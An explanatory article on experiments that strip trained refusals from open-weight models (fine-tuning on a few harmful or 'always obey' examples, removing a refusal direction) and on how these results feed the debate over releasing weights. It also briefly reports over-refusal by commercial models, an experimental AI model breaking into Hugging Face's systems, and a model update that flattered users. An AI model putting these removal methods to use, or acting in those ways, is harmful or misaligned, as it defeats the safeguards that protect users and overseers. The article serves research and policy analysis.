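# Safety-removal experiments as evidence in the debate over open-weight AI models

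## Open-weight models and the safeguards built into them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Llama, from the American company Meta, are the most downloaded families. Users can reach a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, only through the developer's website or programming interface. Developers of both kinds usually train their models to refuse harmful requests, and they add filters and monitoring around the models where they can. The term "safeguards" covers both the training and these external measures.

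From 2023 on, researchers showed that a person with a model's weights can undo its refusal training quickly and cheaply. Their experiments have since served as evidence in the dispute over whether governments should restrict the release of weights.

### What a release hands over

A language model converts the text it receives into numbers, then multiplies and adds them using other numbers, called weights, to predict the text that should follow. The largest version of Llama 2, a model Meta released in 2023, has 70 billion weights. Their values are set by training rather than chosen by engineers. Training runs the model over a vast body of example text and adjusts the weights slightly whenever a prediction is off. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency that reported on open weights in 2024, explains that the weights encode what a model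 has learned. The same files contain a model's skill at chemistry or Portuguese and its trained refusals.

Someone who downloads those files can run the model on a laptop if it is small, or on rented servers if it is not, without sending anything to the developer. Hospitals and banks may want this for confidentiality, but it also leaves the developer with no record of the requests and no user account to close. The user can also change the model's weights. People do this for ordinary reasons, such as adapting a model to a neglected language or to drafting legal documents, but NTIA pointed out that open weights also make harmful changes easier.

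An open-weight model need not be open source in the strict sense. Developers of open-weight models generally withhold their training data and code, and some, including Meta, attach licence conditions to the weights. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, describes a range of access from fully private to fully open. Fine-tuning interfaces fall in the middle and blur the distinction between open and closed models, because they are paid services that let customers retrain a closed model without holding its weights.

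A developer cannot recall a model after releasing its weights. Deleting the original from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, leaves the copies on other people's disks, and anyone who has one can share it again. Bengio and colleagues still consider deletion a significant barrier to many casual users, who will not look elsewhere, though a determined person will. The French company Mistral published its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central server to shut down. Altered models also spread through copying. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a 10a Labs survey of models with their refusals removed, found that other people had repackaged each one 2.4 times on average, so copies persist after the original is gone.

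The developer of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch. The largest models are a partial exception to this loss of control because they tend to run in commercial data centres, so NTIA treated size as a factor in whether legal takedown requests can work.

### How a refusal gets into the weights

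Llama 2 is a convenient example because Meta described its safety training in some detail when it released the model. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) begins with pretraining, in which the model was trained on 2 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one). A pretrained model can plausibly continue almost any text, whatever the text is for. Fine-tuning then trains that model further on a small set of new examples. It adjusts the weights in the same way as pretraining, but starts from weights that already work. Much of Llama 2's fine-tuning taught it to answer questions helpfully. Safety training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

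Meta's annotators first wrote prompts meant to provoke bad answers, on subjects from theft to eating disorders, together with the safe answers Llama 2 should give. Fine-tuning on these pairs made safe answers more likely. After only a few thousand pairs, the team found that the model's safe answers were often more detailed than the average annotator's, so it changed method. Annotators now compared several answers from the model and picked the safest. The team used these choices to train a second model to score answers for safety, then adjusted Llama 2 until its answers scored highly. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Bengio and colleagues still describe as the main approach in 2026. Meta also put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of dangerous prompts, collected the more careful answers that resulted, and trained the model to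 give those answers without the instruction.

In one of the paper's examples, the prompt requests a scam email asking for 10,000 dollars. An early version of the model wrote a usable letter posing as a robbed traveller. After safety training, the model refused and explained that such emails are unethical and potentially illegal.

Both versions share the same pretraining, and the second stage was not designed to erase what the model had learned about begging letters. Meta had even chosen not to remove toxic material from the pretraining text, partly so that the model could be used for tasks like detecting hate speech, and partly because it would then need fewer examples in safety training. The second stage trained the model to refuse but left most of its knowledge in place, so someone who removes the refusal does not have to teach the model anything new.

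Another of Meta's tests had a similar result. The team trained six versions of the model, keeping the helpfulness data fixed at about 900,000 examples and adding anywhere from none to all of about 100,000 safety examples. As the safety data increased, safety scores rose sharply while average helpfulness stayed flat, as measured by Meta's own scoring models. Touvron and colleagues tested only adding refusals, not removing them. But if refusals can be added with so little effect on everything else, one might suspect that they can be removed with as little effect.

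Researchers measure these safeguards by the refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model declines to answer. They send the model a fixed list of such requests, and people or software judge which replies are refusals. Safety removal means changing a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests but keeps its abilities.

Meta's main safety measure for Llama 2 was the share of replies that broke its safety rules, rather than the refusal rate. Three annotators rated each reply to about 2,000 hostile prompts on a five-point scale, and the majority decided whether it was a violation. Falcon, a rival open model, and the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 each had a violation rate of around 4 percent, but Falcon's replies were typically only a sentence or two long and were less helpful. A model can fail to refuse and still provide nothing useful, so a collapse in the refusal rate does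 not by itself show that a model has become dangerous.

People who want fewer refusals do not necessarily have bad intent, because models also refuse harmless requests. Llama 2 wrongly refused about 0.05 percent of ordinary requests, and a much larger share of 210 requests chosen because they sound alarming but are harmless, such as one for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. Refusals can also hinder legitimate work. Hall recounts in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that after an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face first turned to commercial American models to investigate. These refused to analyse some of the malicious code, and Hugging Face then used a Chinese open-weight model.

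### Why changing a model costs so little

Pretraining the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 took 1,720,320 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, or 196 years on a single chip. Today's leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to Bengio and colleagues. Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model starts with the already trained model and pays only for the additional training.

For a given model, the computing needed for training grows with the amount of text. Llama 2 was pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, while a thousand new examples of 500 tokens each contain half a million. Even with ten passes over those examples, fine-tuning would take roughly 1/400,000 of the computing used for pretraining, or a little over four chip-hours compared with 1.7 million. Real figures depend on the hardware and the method, but no plausible correction would close the gap, which NTIA expected to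 keep widening.

Meta's own safety work cost far more. Over several months, more than 350 people tried to provoke bad answers from the model, and the team used what they found in further training. The model has to refuse harmful requests across thousands of phrasings without also refusing innocent ones. Someone who wants to remove the refusals can skip most of that work and build on the model's extensive training in helpfulness.

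### Which safeguards survive the download

Some safeguards are part of a model's weights, including trained refusals and the effects of leaving dangerous material out of the training text. A model that has never processed virology papers, for example, will probably be less helpful with virology. Providers that run a model on their own computers can also use software to screen requests and answers, monitor for signs of misuse, and close accounts. Bengio and colleagues call these external measures a second line of defence, and developers increasingly combine them with trained refusals so that one layer may catch what another misses. The provider's external measures no longer apply when people run the weights on their own machines.

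| Safeguard | Closed model | Weights on the user's own machine |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Present; users have no direct access to the weights | Present at first; the user can train them away |
| Gaps left by filtering the training text | Present | Present, unless the user fills them with further training |
| Filters on requests and answers | The provider runs them | Absent, unless the user installs them |
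| Monitoring and account bans | The provider runs them | Absent |
| Later corrections | Reach every user | Reach those who choose to download them |

The refusals keep working if a user doesn't alter the model's files, and Bengio and colleagues think that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove them. They are concerned about the highly motivated minority. NTIA acknowledged that users also get around the refusals of closed models, either with cleverly worded prompts, called jailbreaks, or through a fine-tuning interface. But the provider of a closed model may notice and can respond.

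### From Meta's leak to the Chinese lead

In February 2023 Meta announced its first LLaMA model and offered the weights case by case to approved researchers, under a noncommercial licence that it said would help prevent misuse. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary model had leaked to the public. Meta sent takedown requests, and a copy on the code-sharing site GitHub went offline, but 4chan users said they were already running the model at home. *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (Guzman, 2023) described the argument that followed between people who wanted outsiders to be able to examine AI systems and people who feared what bad actors would do with them.

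The LLaMA leak showed how little a takedown can achieve. The leaked model was only pretrained and had no safety training to remove, so the leak provided no evidence about the strength of such training.

With Llama 2, in July 2023, Meta began offering weights to the general public for research and commercial use. The release included a chat version with the safety training described above. Meta also published the plain pretrained version and warned developers to deploy it only after significant safety tuning. It held back the 34-billion-parameter size because it lacked time to test it. Touvron and colleagues argued that open release, "when done safely", would be a net benefit to society. Researchers were now free to alter the weights of a model that had been carefully trained to refuse some requests, and within months they were testing how well those refusals held.

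Over the next two years the lead in open models passed to China. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, date the change in capability to December 2024, when V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, overtook the best American open model on Arena, which ranks models by users' blind comparisons. China took the lead in downloads in the summer of 2025. By March 2026 the Chinese models in their count had 1.15 billion downloads against 723 million for the American ones, and Qwen alone had about twice Llama's total. Download counts are a loose measure of use, since automated systems repeatedly fetch the same files. But people who modify models also shifted toward Chinese ones. In February 2026, 69 percent of new fine-tuned versions and other adaptations started from Qwen and 11 percent from Llama.

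American companies still release open-weight models. OpenAI published open weights in August 2025, for the first time since 2019, and Amazon released its Ergo model on December 1, 2026. But the strongest open models are Chinese. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rated GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026, and about level with an OpenAI model from the previous December. By December 3, the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot AI. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put it 93 days behind the best publicly available closed model, and Ergo 177 days behind.

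Developers lose control of an open-weight model once they release it, so the period before release matters more as models improve. Z.ai at first gave its next model, GLM-5.3, only to selected security partners in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Companies are split over openness. Constantin (2026) reports in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta were among 25 signatories of a July 2026 open letter defending open weights, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign.

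Both sides of the policy debate accept that someone with a model's weights can remove the safeguards built into them. One side concludes that nobody should rely on those safeguards when deciding whether to release a model. The other asks how much danger the release adds beyond what people can already do with closed models, earlier open models and other technology.

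## What the safety-removal experiments did and found

Five studies published between October 2023 and July 2024 are the main evidence that people can undo a model's safety training once they have its weights. In each, researchers fine-tuned models that normally refused harmful requests, then compared how the models responded to such requests before and after. They also tested whether the altered models were still good at ordinary tasks.

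### Who ran the studies

Two of the five came from universities and large research laboratories. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues at Princeton, Virginia Tech, IBM Research and Stanford tested the smallest Llama 2 chat model, which has 7 billion weights, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune. In *Shadow Alignment* (2023), Yang, Wang and colleagues at UC Santa Barbara, Fudan University and Shanghai AI Laboratory tested eight open-weight models from five organisations.

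The other three came from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous uses of AI, and its collaborators. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) covered all three sizes of the Llama 2 chat model, up to 70 billion weights. *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) used the 13-billion version, and *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) used Llama 3. Among the collaborators, Gade was at Conjecture, an AI company, and at IIIT Lucknow, an Indian technical institute. Lermen listed Palisade in 2023 but was unaffiliated by the time of a May 2024 revision.

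The two best-known figures, "$200" and "minutes", come from Palisade and its collaborators, though they are easily misattributed to the universities. The universities produced the most thoroughly reviewed result, which Qi and colleagues published in the main programme of ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. Yang and colleagues presented a poster at one of the conference's workshops, where review is usually lighter, and Lermen and Rogers-Smith gave a talk at the same workshop.

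The researchers also drew different conclusions about release. Yang and colleagues said they favoured open release and wanted stronger protection for open models, while the Palisade papers of 2023 urged developers to assess the risk of fine-tuning before publishing any weights. Their measurements still agree, which makes it less likely that their policy views shaped the results.

The table gives the main results. The figures rise in studies that counted harmful answers and fall in those that counted refusals.

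| Study | Model | Budget | Before and after | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Llama 2, 7 billion | 100 examples | Harmful answers: 0.3% to 80.0% | Scores given only for GPT-3.5 |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo (closed) | 10 examples, under $0.20 | Harmful answers: 1.8% to 88.8% | With 100 examples, 8.0 to 7.5 out of 10 |
| Yang and colleagues | Eight open models, 7 to 13 billion | 100 examples, one chip-hour | Harmful answers: 0–25.5% to 98–99.5% | Average of six tests moved by −1.0 to +2.6 points |
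| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2, 70 billion | Under $200, one chip | Refusals: 95% to 0.6% | 62 to 63 and 82 to 83 on two tests |
| Gade and colleagues | Llama 2, 13 billion | Under $200 | Refusals: 99% to 2% | Slightly worse on most of eight tests |
| Volkov | Llama 3, 8 billion | 5 minutes, under $0.50 | Harmful answers, by category: 0–23% to 86–97% | Maths 76 to 68, five other tests within 5 points |
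| Volkov | Llama 3, 70 billion | 45 minutes, under $2.50 | Harmful answers, by category: 6–40% to 91–100% | Maths 92 to 87, five other tests within about 2 points |

Volkov's ranges leave out copyright, a category that followed a different scoring rule and gave a very different result.

### How few examples it took

Meta had used about 100,000 safety examples on Llama 2. Qi and colleagues found that ten harmful examples were enough to raise the share of harmful answers from 0.3 to 50 percent. Fifty examples raised it to 80 percent, and 100 raised it no further. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, where harmful answers rose to 93 percent after 50 examples, 99.5 percent after 100 and 100 percent after 500.

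So few examples can hardly have taught the models much about crime or malware. Yang and colleagues tested this by asking about illegal activity, hate speech and malware, which they had kept out of the new training examples, and the models still answered. The examples were also all in English, yet the altered Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 98.5 percent of the same questions in Chinese and 92.5 percent in French. The simplest explanation is that fine-tuning had removed a general tendency to refuse.

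Another experiment by Qi and colleagues supports this reading. They wrote ten short conversations that contained nothing harmful and presented the model as an assistant that always obeys. Fine-tuning on these raised the share of test requests that received harmful answers from zero to 87 percent for GPT-3.5 and from zero to as much as 72 percent for Llama 2. OpenAI's checks on customers' training data did not stop the fine-tuning of GPT-3.5, and other researchers soon obtained a similar result with GPT-4.

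### What "$200" and "minutes" refer to

Lermen and colleagues spent at most $200, the highest budget in the table, on renting one chip and having a language model write the training examples. Yang and colleagues, who worked with models smaller than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, reported using a single chip-hour, which would cost $1.50 at the rate Gade and colleagues assumed. None of these budgets includes the researchers' own time or skill.

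The "minutes" cover only computing time. They exclude the work of preparing the examples, because Volkov reused sets from the two earlier Palisade studies, one of about 18,000 question-and-answer pairs and a better one of about 5,000. Standard methods took 5 minutes for the smaller Llama 3 and 45 minutes for the larger one. The abstract's figures of one minute and 30 minutes come from newer methods.

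Volkov also described a trend in the compute needed for removal, from hundreds of chip-hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. The 2022 figure is weak because it was scaled up to the largest LLaMA from the 24 chip-hours a different team spent teaching the smallest LLaMA to follow ordinary instructions. Meta did not announce LLaMA until 2023, and the model had no safety training to remove. The 2023 figure rests on private communication about BadLlama. Removal clearly came to need little compute, but these three figures are too rough to show how fast the requirement fell.

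In practice the cost per user may be close to zero, because one person can do the work for everyone else. Volkov's method produces an add-on file of less than 100 megabytes that anyone can combine with their own copy of Llama 3. By Volkov's count, the first good version of the larger Llama 3 without refusals appeared 20 days after the model's release.

When Lermen and colleagues published the first version of their paper, other people had already released versions of Llama 2 that would help with malicious tasks. They had made most of these without removing any safety training, by training the plain pretrained model to follow instructions on examples that included no refusals. Making the chat model's refusals harder to remove would not have stopped this.

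### Harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals too

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers, without trying to remove safeguards. Fine-tuning on one collection, Alpaca, raised the share of harmful answers from 0.3 to 16 percent for Llama 2 and from 5.5 to 32 percent for GPT-3.5. A second, Dolly, produced slightly smaller increases. Training Llama 2 to discuss images raised its share of harmful answers from zero to 19 percent.

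They offer two possible explanations, that the model forgets some of its safety training as it learns something else, or that training for helpfulness conflicts with training for caution. More passes over the Alpaca examples did not reduce safety further. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently the most affected, which suggests that the original safety training covered some subjects less well than others.

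The effect is much smaller than with deliberate removal, and the altered models still gave no fully harmful answer to most requests. But it concerns many more people. Qi and colleagues give the example of a company that adapts a model into a tutor for high-school students and assumes the original safeguards still hold. The effect also makes it harder to judge intent from the models people share online, since someone who only wanted a better legal assistant may have weakened its refusals by accident.

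### How well general ability survived

All five studies found that removing refusals did not ruin the model. If it had, the finding that refusals can be removed would matter little. Some of the altered models did, however, lose more capability than the summaries suggest.

The largest losses were in GPT-3.5. Qi and colleagues used a test that scores models from 1 to 10 on general conversation and reasoning. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples lowered GPT-3.5's score from 8.0 to 7.5, but the ten conversations about obedience lowered it to 6.6, roughly the level of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. The harmless Alpaca examples lowered it about as much. This suggests that the losses came from narrow or low-quality training examples and had little to do with the removal of refusals.

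Volkov reported minimal losses, which is true of most of the tests. The exception is grade-school mathematics, where the smaller Llama 3 model's score fell by about 8 points and the larger model's by about 5. Volkov used shortened versions of the standard tests, so small differences may be noise, but both models' mathematics scores fell.

Yang and colleagues found that several of their altered models scored higher on reasoning or reading comprehension, and they suspect that safety training had been holding these abilities back. Qi and colleagues found mixed results on legal tasks. When they asked for ten court cases relevant to fair use, the original GPT-3.5 made up hypothetical ones, while the altered model cited real ones. The altered model was also better at supplying missing citations, though it was still right only 7.5 percent of the time, and it was worse at yes-or-no questions of legal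 reasoning.

These are mostly school and exam questions. They show that the model still works, which is necessary for misuse, but they don't test whether it can competently help with a serious crime.

### Why trained refusals come off so easily

Two lines of work from 2024 offer an explanation. One looks at the model's answer, the other at what happens inside the model.

A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each based on the tokens before it. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi and a partly different group of co-authors argued that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of the answer. An answer that opens with an apology naturally continues as a refusal, so training can prevent most harmful answers by changing how they open while leaving the rest of the model's behaviour much as it was. Anyone who then changes the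 opening gets the old behaviour back. The researchers worked with Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, which they considered the open models whose safety training came closest to that of leading closed models.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) repeated the measurement and found that standard training still has much of its effect near the start of an answer. Training in stages made the effect between the 20th and the 100th token 2.7 times as strong, on average across three models. So refusals are shallow partly because of how developers train models, and developers could make them deeper. Training in stages helped against tricks that force the model's opening words, which are easier to withstand than retraining.

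The second explanation concerns the model's internal state. A model processes text as long lists of numbers, which can be pictured as points in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), by Andy Arditi and colleagues, compared the average points for harmful and harmless requests and found that refusal depends on a single direction, given by the difference between them. When the researchers removed this direction, chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions largely stopped refusing. Adding it made the models refuse harmless instructions as well.

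Because the behaviour depends on so little, it is easy to remove without disturbing the rest of the model. People who share altered models online soon turned the result into a routine method, called "abliteration", that needs no further training. Volkov tested it on Llama 3, using altered weights from Arditi's team, and found it worked about as well as fine-tuning.

Later research has found the single-direction account of refusal too simple. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, summarises two results from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that a model represents the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, so it may still represent a request as harmful while answering it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal,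 from safety refusals to cases where the model lacks the ability, and found a different direction for each. But pushing a model along any of these directions had much the same effect, and the kinds of refusal shared a common core. Removing one direction left other components of refusal in place.

These corrections change the explanation of how refusal works more than the practical conclusion that people can remove it. Refusal may be spread over more parts of newer models, but it is still separate enough from the rest of the model to be removed.

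### Whether it still holds for current models

The clearest evidence comes from OpenAI, which has little reason to exaggerate the weakness of its own safeguards. It wanted to know how dangerous malicious users could make its open-weight gpt-oss models, and began by training one to stop refusing requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that refusals fell to nearly 0 percent while ability held up on tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. This took only mild adjustment of the training, even though gpt-oss had gone through extensive safety training. But OpenAI used its own experts and computers, so the result is weak evidence of how much an outsider would have to spend.

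*Fool's Gold* (2026), which proposes a defence against safety removal, describes a newer training method for removing safeguards that needs just one prompt and preserves the model's usefulness. It also reports that the simplest ways of looking for a refusal direction can fail, which fits the finding that refusal is more complicated than it first appeared.

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compares Qwen3.8, Gemma 4, Olmo 3.1 and Mistral Small 3.2 with their predecessors to test whether refusals are becoming harder to remove. Its title gives the answer as "not uniformly". If developers were making steady progress, one would expect a clearer yes. The comparison covers methods that edit a model's internal directions, and it does not include Kimi or GLM, the families behind the strongest open models of 2026. There is good reason to expect the same result for those families, since nobody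 has described a reason they should differ.

Many current models can reason at length before they answer, and users can often turn this on or off. *Fool's Gold* notes that the setting measurably affects how well attacks work, yet studies of tampering rarely state which setting was used. A refusal rate for a 2026 model may therefore be harder to interpret than one for Llama 2.

### What the percentages count

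The studies used different questions, which affects their results. A common choice was AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful instructions. Lermen and colleagues found that 24 of these are variations on how to build a bomb, and that the list omits large-scale dangers such as biological weapons. Their team and Gade's therefore also used their own list, RefusalBench, which has 783 prompts in seven categories. GPT-4 wrote most of these prompts from samples.

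Qi and colleagues based their 330 questions on the uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. This makes the test broad, but political campaigning and personal financial advice count as much as malware and violence. An answer counts as harmful if it breaks a company's rules, though some such answers would be ordinary coming from a human adviser.

The choice of judge can matter even more. Qi and colleagues ran five automatic judges over the same answers from GPT-3.5 after fine-tuning on ten harmful examples. GPT-4, using OpenAI's rules and a five-point scale, gave 89 percent of them the worst score. A search for typical refusal phrases counted 77 percent as harmful. OpenAI's content filter flagged 10 percent, and two filters for toxic language flagged less than 4 percent each. The filters look for offensive language, so they can miss politely worded instructions for fraud.

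Phrase searches misclassify both harmful and harmless answers. One of the altered models answered a question about smuggling drugs on commercial flights, but the search counted the answer as a refusal because it contained the word "illegal". Another model, asked for a scientific article linking vaccines to autism, wrote one explaining that there is no such link. The search counted that article as harmful because it contained no apology.

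GPT-4 did better. Four members of the team scored 400 answers themselves. Their agreement with GPT-4, measured so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.79 on whether an answer was harmful but only 0.54 on the full five-point scale. The published percentages count only answers with the highest score, so they depend on the finer distinctions that GPT-4 and the human judges agreed on less often.

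Lermen and colleagues first reported that the unmodified 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 refused 79 percent of the RefusalBench prompts. In their revision the figure was 95 percent, for the same model and the same number of prompts. The revision does not explain the change. They searched for refusal phrases both times, and a different list of phrases could account for it. The altered model's refusal rate hardly changed, from 0.5 to 0.6 percent, and a person had read every one of its answers. The drop in refusals is very large in both versions, but any exact "before" figure quoted in a policy document is rather unstable.

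That baseline also depends on how the user asks. When Lermen and colleagues tried a simple jailbreak on the unmodified Llama 2 models, the refusal rate on AdvBench fell from nearly 100 percent to between 35 and 55 percent. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that models that would otherwise refuse questions about hazardous knowledge stopped refusing when they had to reply with the letter of a multiple-choice answer.

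A more serious limit is that a reply can count as harmful without being useful. Volkov writes that the measure in Badllama 3 captures "an attempt to reply, not the quality of reply". If a model tries to write malware and the code does not run, the attempt still counts as a success for the attacker. Copyright was the only category in which the model had to succeed at the task, by reproducing the protected text correctly. The larger Llama 3 did no better on those questions after fine-tuning, scoring 33 percent before and 32 percent after. Reciting a text from memory is a special task, though, because removing a refusal cannot supply text that a model never memorised.

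Two studies came closer to measuring quality. Gade and colleagues hired three people to judge whether each answer was a refusal, without knowing which model had written it, and they disagreed in only 3 percent of cases. Another evaluator rated how helpful the answers were. The altered model's averages fell between "moderately helpful" and "very helpful", while the original Llama 2 was completely unhelpful. In the study by Yang and colleagues, two annotators rated 76 percent of the answers from an altered 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 as extremely harmful. These ratings show that the answers were on topic and looked useful. Nobody checked whether the instructions would work, or whether they went beyond what a search engine would find.

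None of the five studies measured real-world harm or tested whether people with an altered model did better at a harmful task than people without one. Qi and colleagues called their assessment of harm "somewhat conceptual" and said that judging how realistic and serious the harms are would take experts in each field. Gade and colleagues thought Llama 2 could probably already cause harm at scale, but wrote that the severity was unknown. By their 2024 revision, Lermen and colleagues described the risk of misuse from existing models as limited, citing two early studies of uplift, and based their warning on future models.

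## The argument that safeguards cannot survive open release

On the inherent-fragility view, nobody can rely on a model's built-in safeguards once its weights are public. The fullest early statement of this view is *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), a paper led from the Centre for the Governance of AI and published that September, shortly before the first fine-tuning studies. One of its main examples was the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose safety filter users could remove by deleting a single line of code. Trained refusals are harder to remove because they are part of the weights, but researchers soon showed with Llama 2 that this could also be done cheaply.

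### The steps of the argument

The papers by Seger's team and by the BadLlama researchers together supply four premises:

1. Removing the safeguards is cheap. Seger and colleagues knew of no method "to reliably prevent this". After doing it themselves, Gade and colleagues wrote that safety fine-tuning "cannot be considered an effective defense against language model misuse".
2. Release is irreversible. If serious harm follows, Seger and colleagues wrote, "there is no 'undo' function".
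3. Nobody can monitor use. The owner of a fine-tuning interface can inspect the examples that customers send in, while people who have the weights can fine-tune them "without oversight".
4. Future models will be more dangerous. Gade and colleagues expected the harm to extend from fraud and harassment to helping people develop weapons of mass destruction.

The conclusion is that a developer's safety training should count for nothing in the decision to release a model.

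The claims about irreversibility and monitoring are hard to dispute. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people download from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

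Publishing a corrected version of an open model helps less than it would with ordinary software. A software update usually benefits the person who installs it, but Seger and colleagues point out that a safety update to a model often removes a capability. Criminals have a reason to keep the old version, and so do other users who want that capability, such as people who make nude art with an image generator.

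The claim about future danger is a forecast, and there was little evidence for it in 2023. Gade and colleagues relied on the general trend towards more data and computing, and cited Senate testimony by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, that AI might supply the missing pieces of bioweapons production within two or three years. Seger and colleagues thought it prudent to assume that the next generation of models could pose extreme risks, but said in a footnote that they were neither predicting this nor claiming that existing models were already too risky.

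The later *Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) defines the "safety gap" as the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. It estimates dangerous capability by multiplying the share of dangerous requests that a model answers by the share of multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects that it gets right. For example, a hypothetical model that gets 70 percent of the questions right scores 0.035 if it answers 5 percent of dangerous requests, and 0.665 if removing its safeguards raises that to 95 percent. Once a model answers nearly every dangerous request, its score depends mostly on its knowledge of hazardous subjects.

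In tests on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, the gap widened as the models got larger. That supports the forecast in one respect, since larger models have more dangerous knowledge that users could get if the models stopped refusing. But the measure is crude, because a model that answered every request and knew nothing would still score about 0.25 by guessing on four-choice questions. Dombrowski and colleagues would have preferred realistic tasks with answers written by experts, but they knew of no such test and thought that publishing one could be dangerous.

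Open models have also come close to closed ones on some of these subjects. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI found that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below its leading closed model on a test of practical knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. A high score on such a test is a reason for concern, though answering questions about laboratory work is much easier than doing it.

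### How to judge a model, and whether to release it

People draw two conclusions from this argument. The weaker one is that a model should be assessed as if its safeguards were already gone. The stronger one is that developers should not publish the weights of any model above some level of capability.

The experiments directly support the weak conclusion. If a hundred training examples and a small budget can remove a model's refusals, testing the intact model reveals little about the version a determined user will have. This holds even for a harmless model, which would pass an assessment with its refusals removed.

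Safety training can reduce accidents and casual misuse after release, so "count for nothing" is too strong as a general statement about it. Unaltered copies still refuse harmful requests, which may matter a great deal to a distressed teenager asking about self-harm. But a developer cannot count on safety training to reduce the risk from someone who means to remove it.

The strong conclusion, that the weights should be withheld, also requires showing that a model stripped of its safeguards could do enough harm to outweigh the benefits of release. If a model cannot help anyone build a weapon, removing its safeguards makes it more compliant but does not give it that ability. The five fine-tuning studies did not measure whether the harm would outweigh the benefits.

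Seger and colleagues thought that open release had brought substantial net benefits so far. They concluded only that developers should hold back the weights of some very capable future models, "at least initially". They expected that a model might become safe to release later, as society built up its defences.

One can accept that safeguards are fragile and still oppose restricting release. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) agrees that a few dozen examples can strip a model of its safeguards, but argues that restriction would push people towards unmonitored services and smuggled chips, and would make countries without the computing power to train their own models more dependent on foreign providers. Gomes would rather build controls into the chips that run the models. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers was unlikely to keep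 comparable capabilities from malicious actors elsewhere. If he is right, withholding a dangerous model might achieve little, even if its safeguards are weak.

### What holders of the view ask for

The most direct demand from people who make this argument is that developers test a model with its safeguards removed before releasing it. Seger and colleagues wanted risk assessments to consider how easily people could remove safeguards and distribute "uncensored" versions, and they called it crucial that outside testers be able to fine-tune the model. Few developers have reported such tests. In 2025 Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models' dangerous capabilities with the safeguards removed. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before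 release.

Such tests are hard to do well. Casper and colleagues note that results vary with the training examples and settings, and that a safeguard that withstands one kind of tampering may fail against another. A model that still looks safe after one attempt to remove its safeguards may therefore have faced only a poor attempt. Attackers may also try to add harmful abilities, so a thorough test would have to cover those too. Gade and colleagues expected that fine-tuning could make a model considerably better at deception or harassment, though they did not try it.

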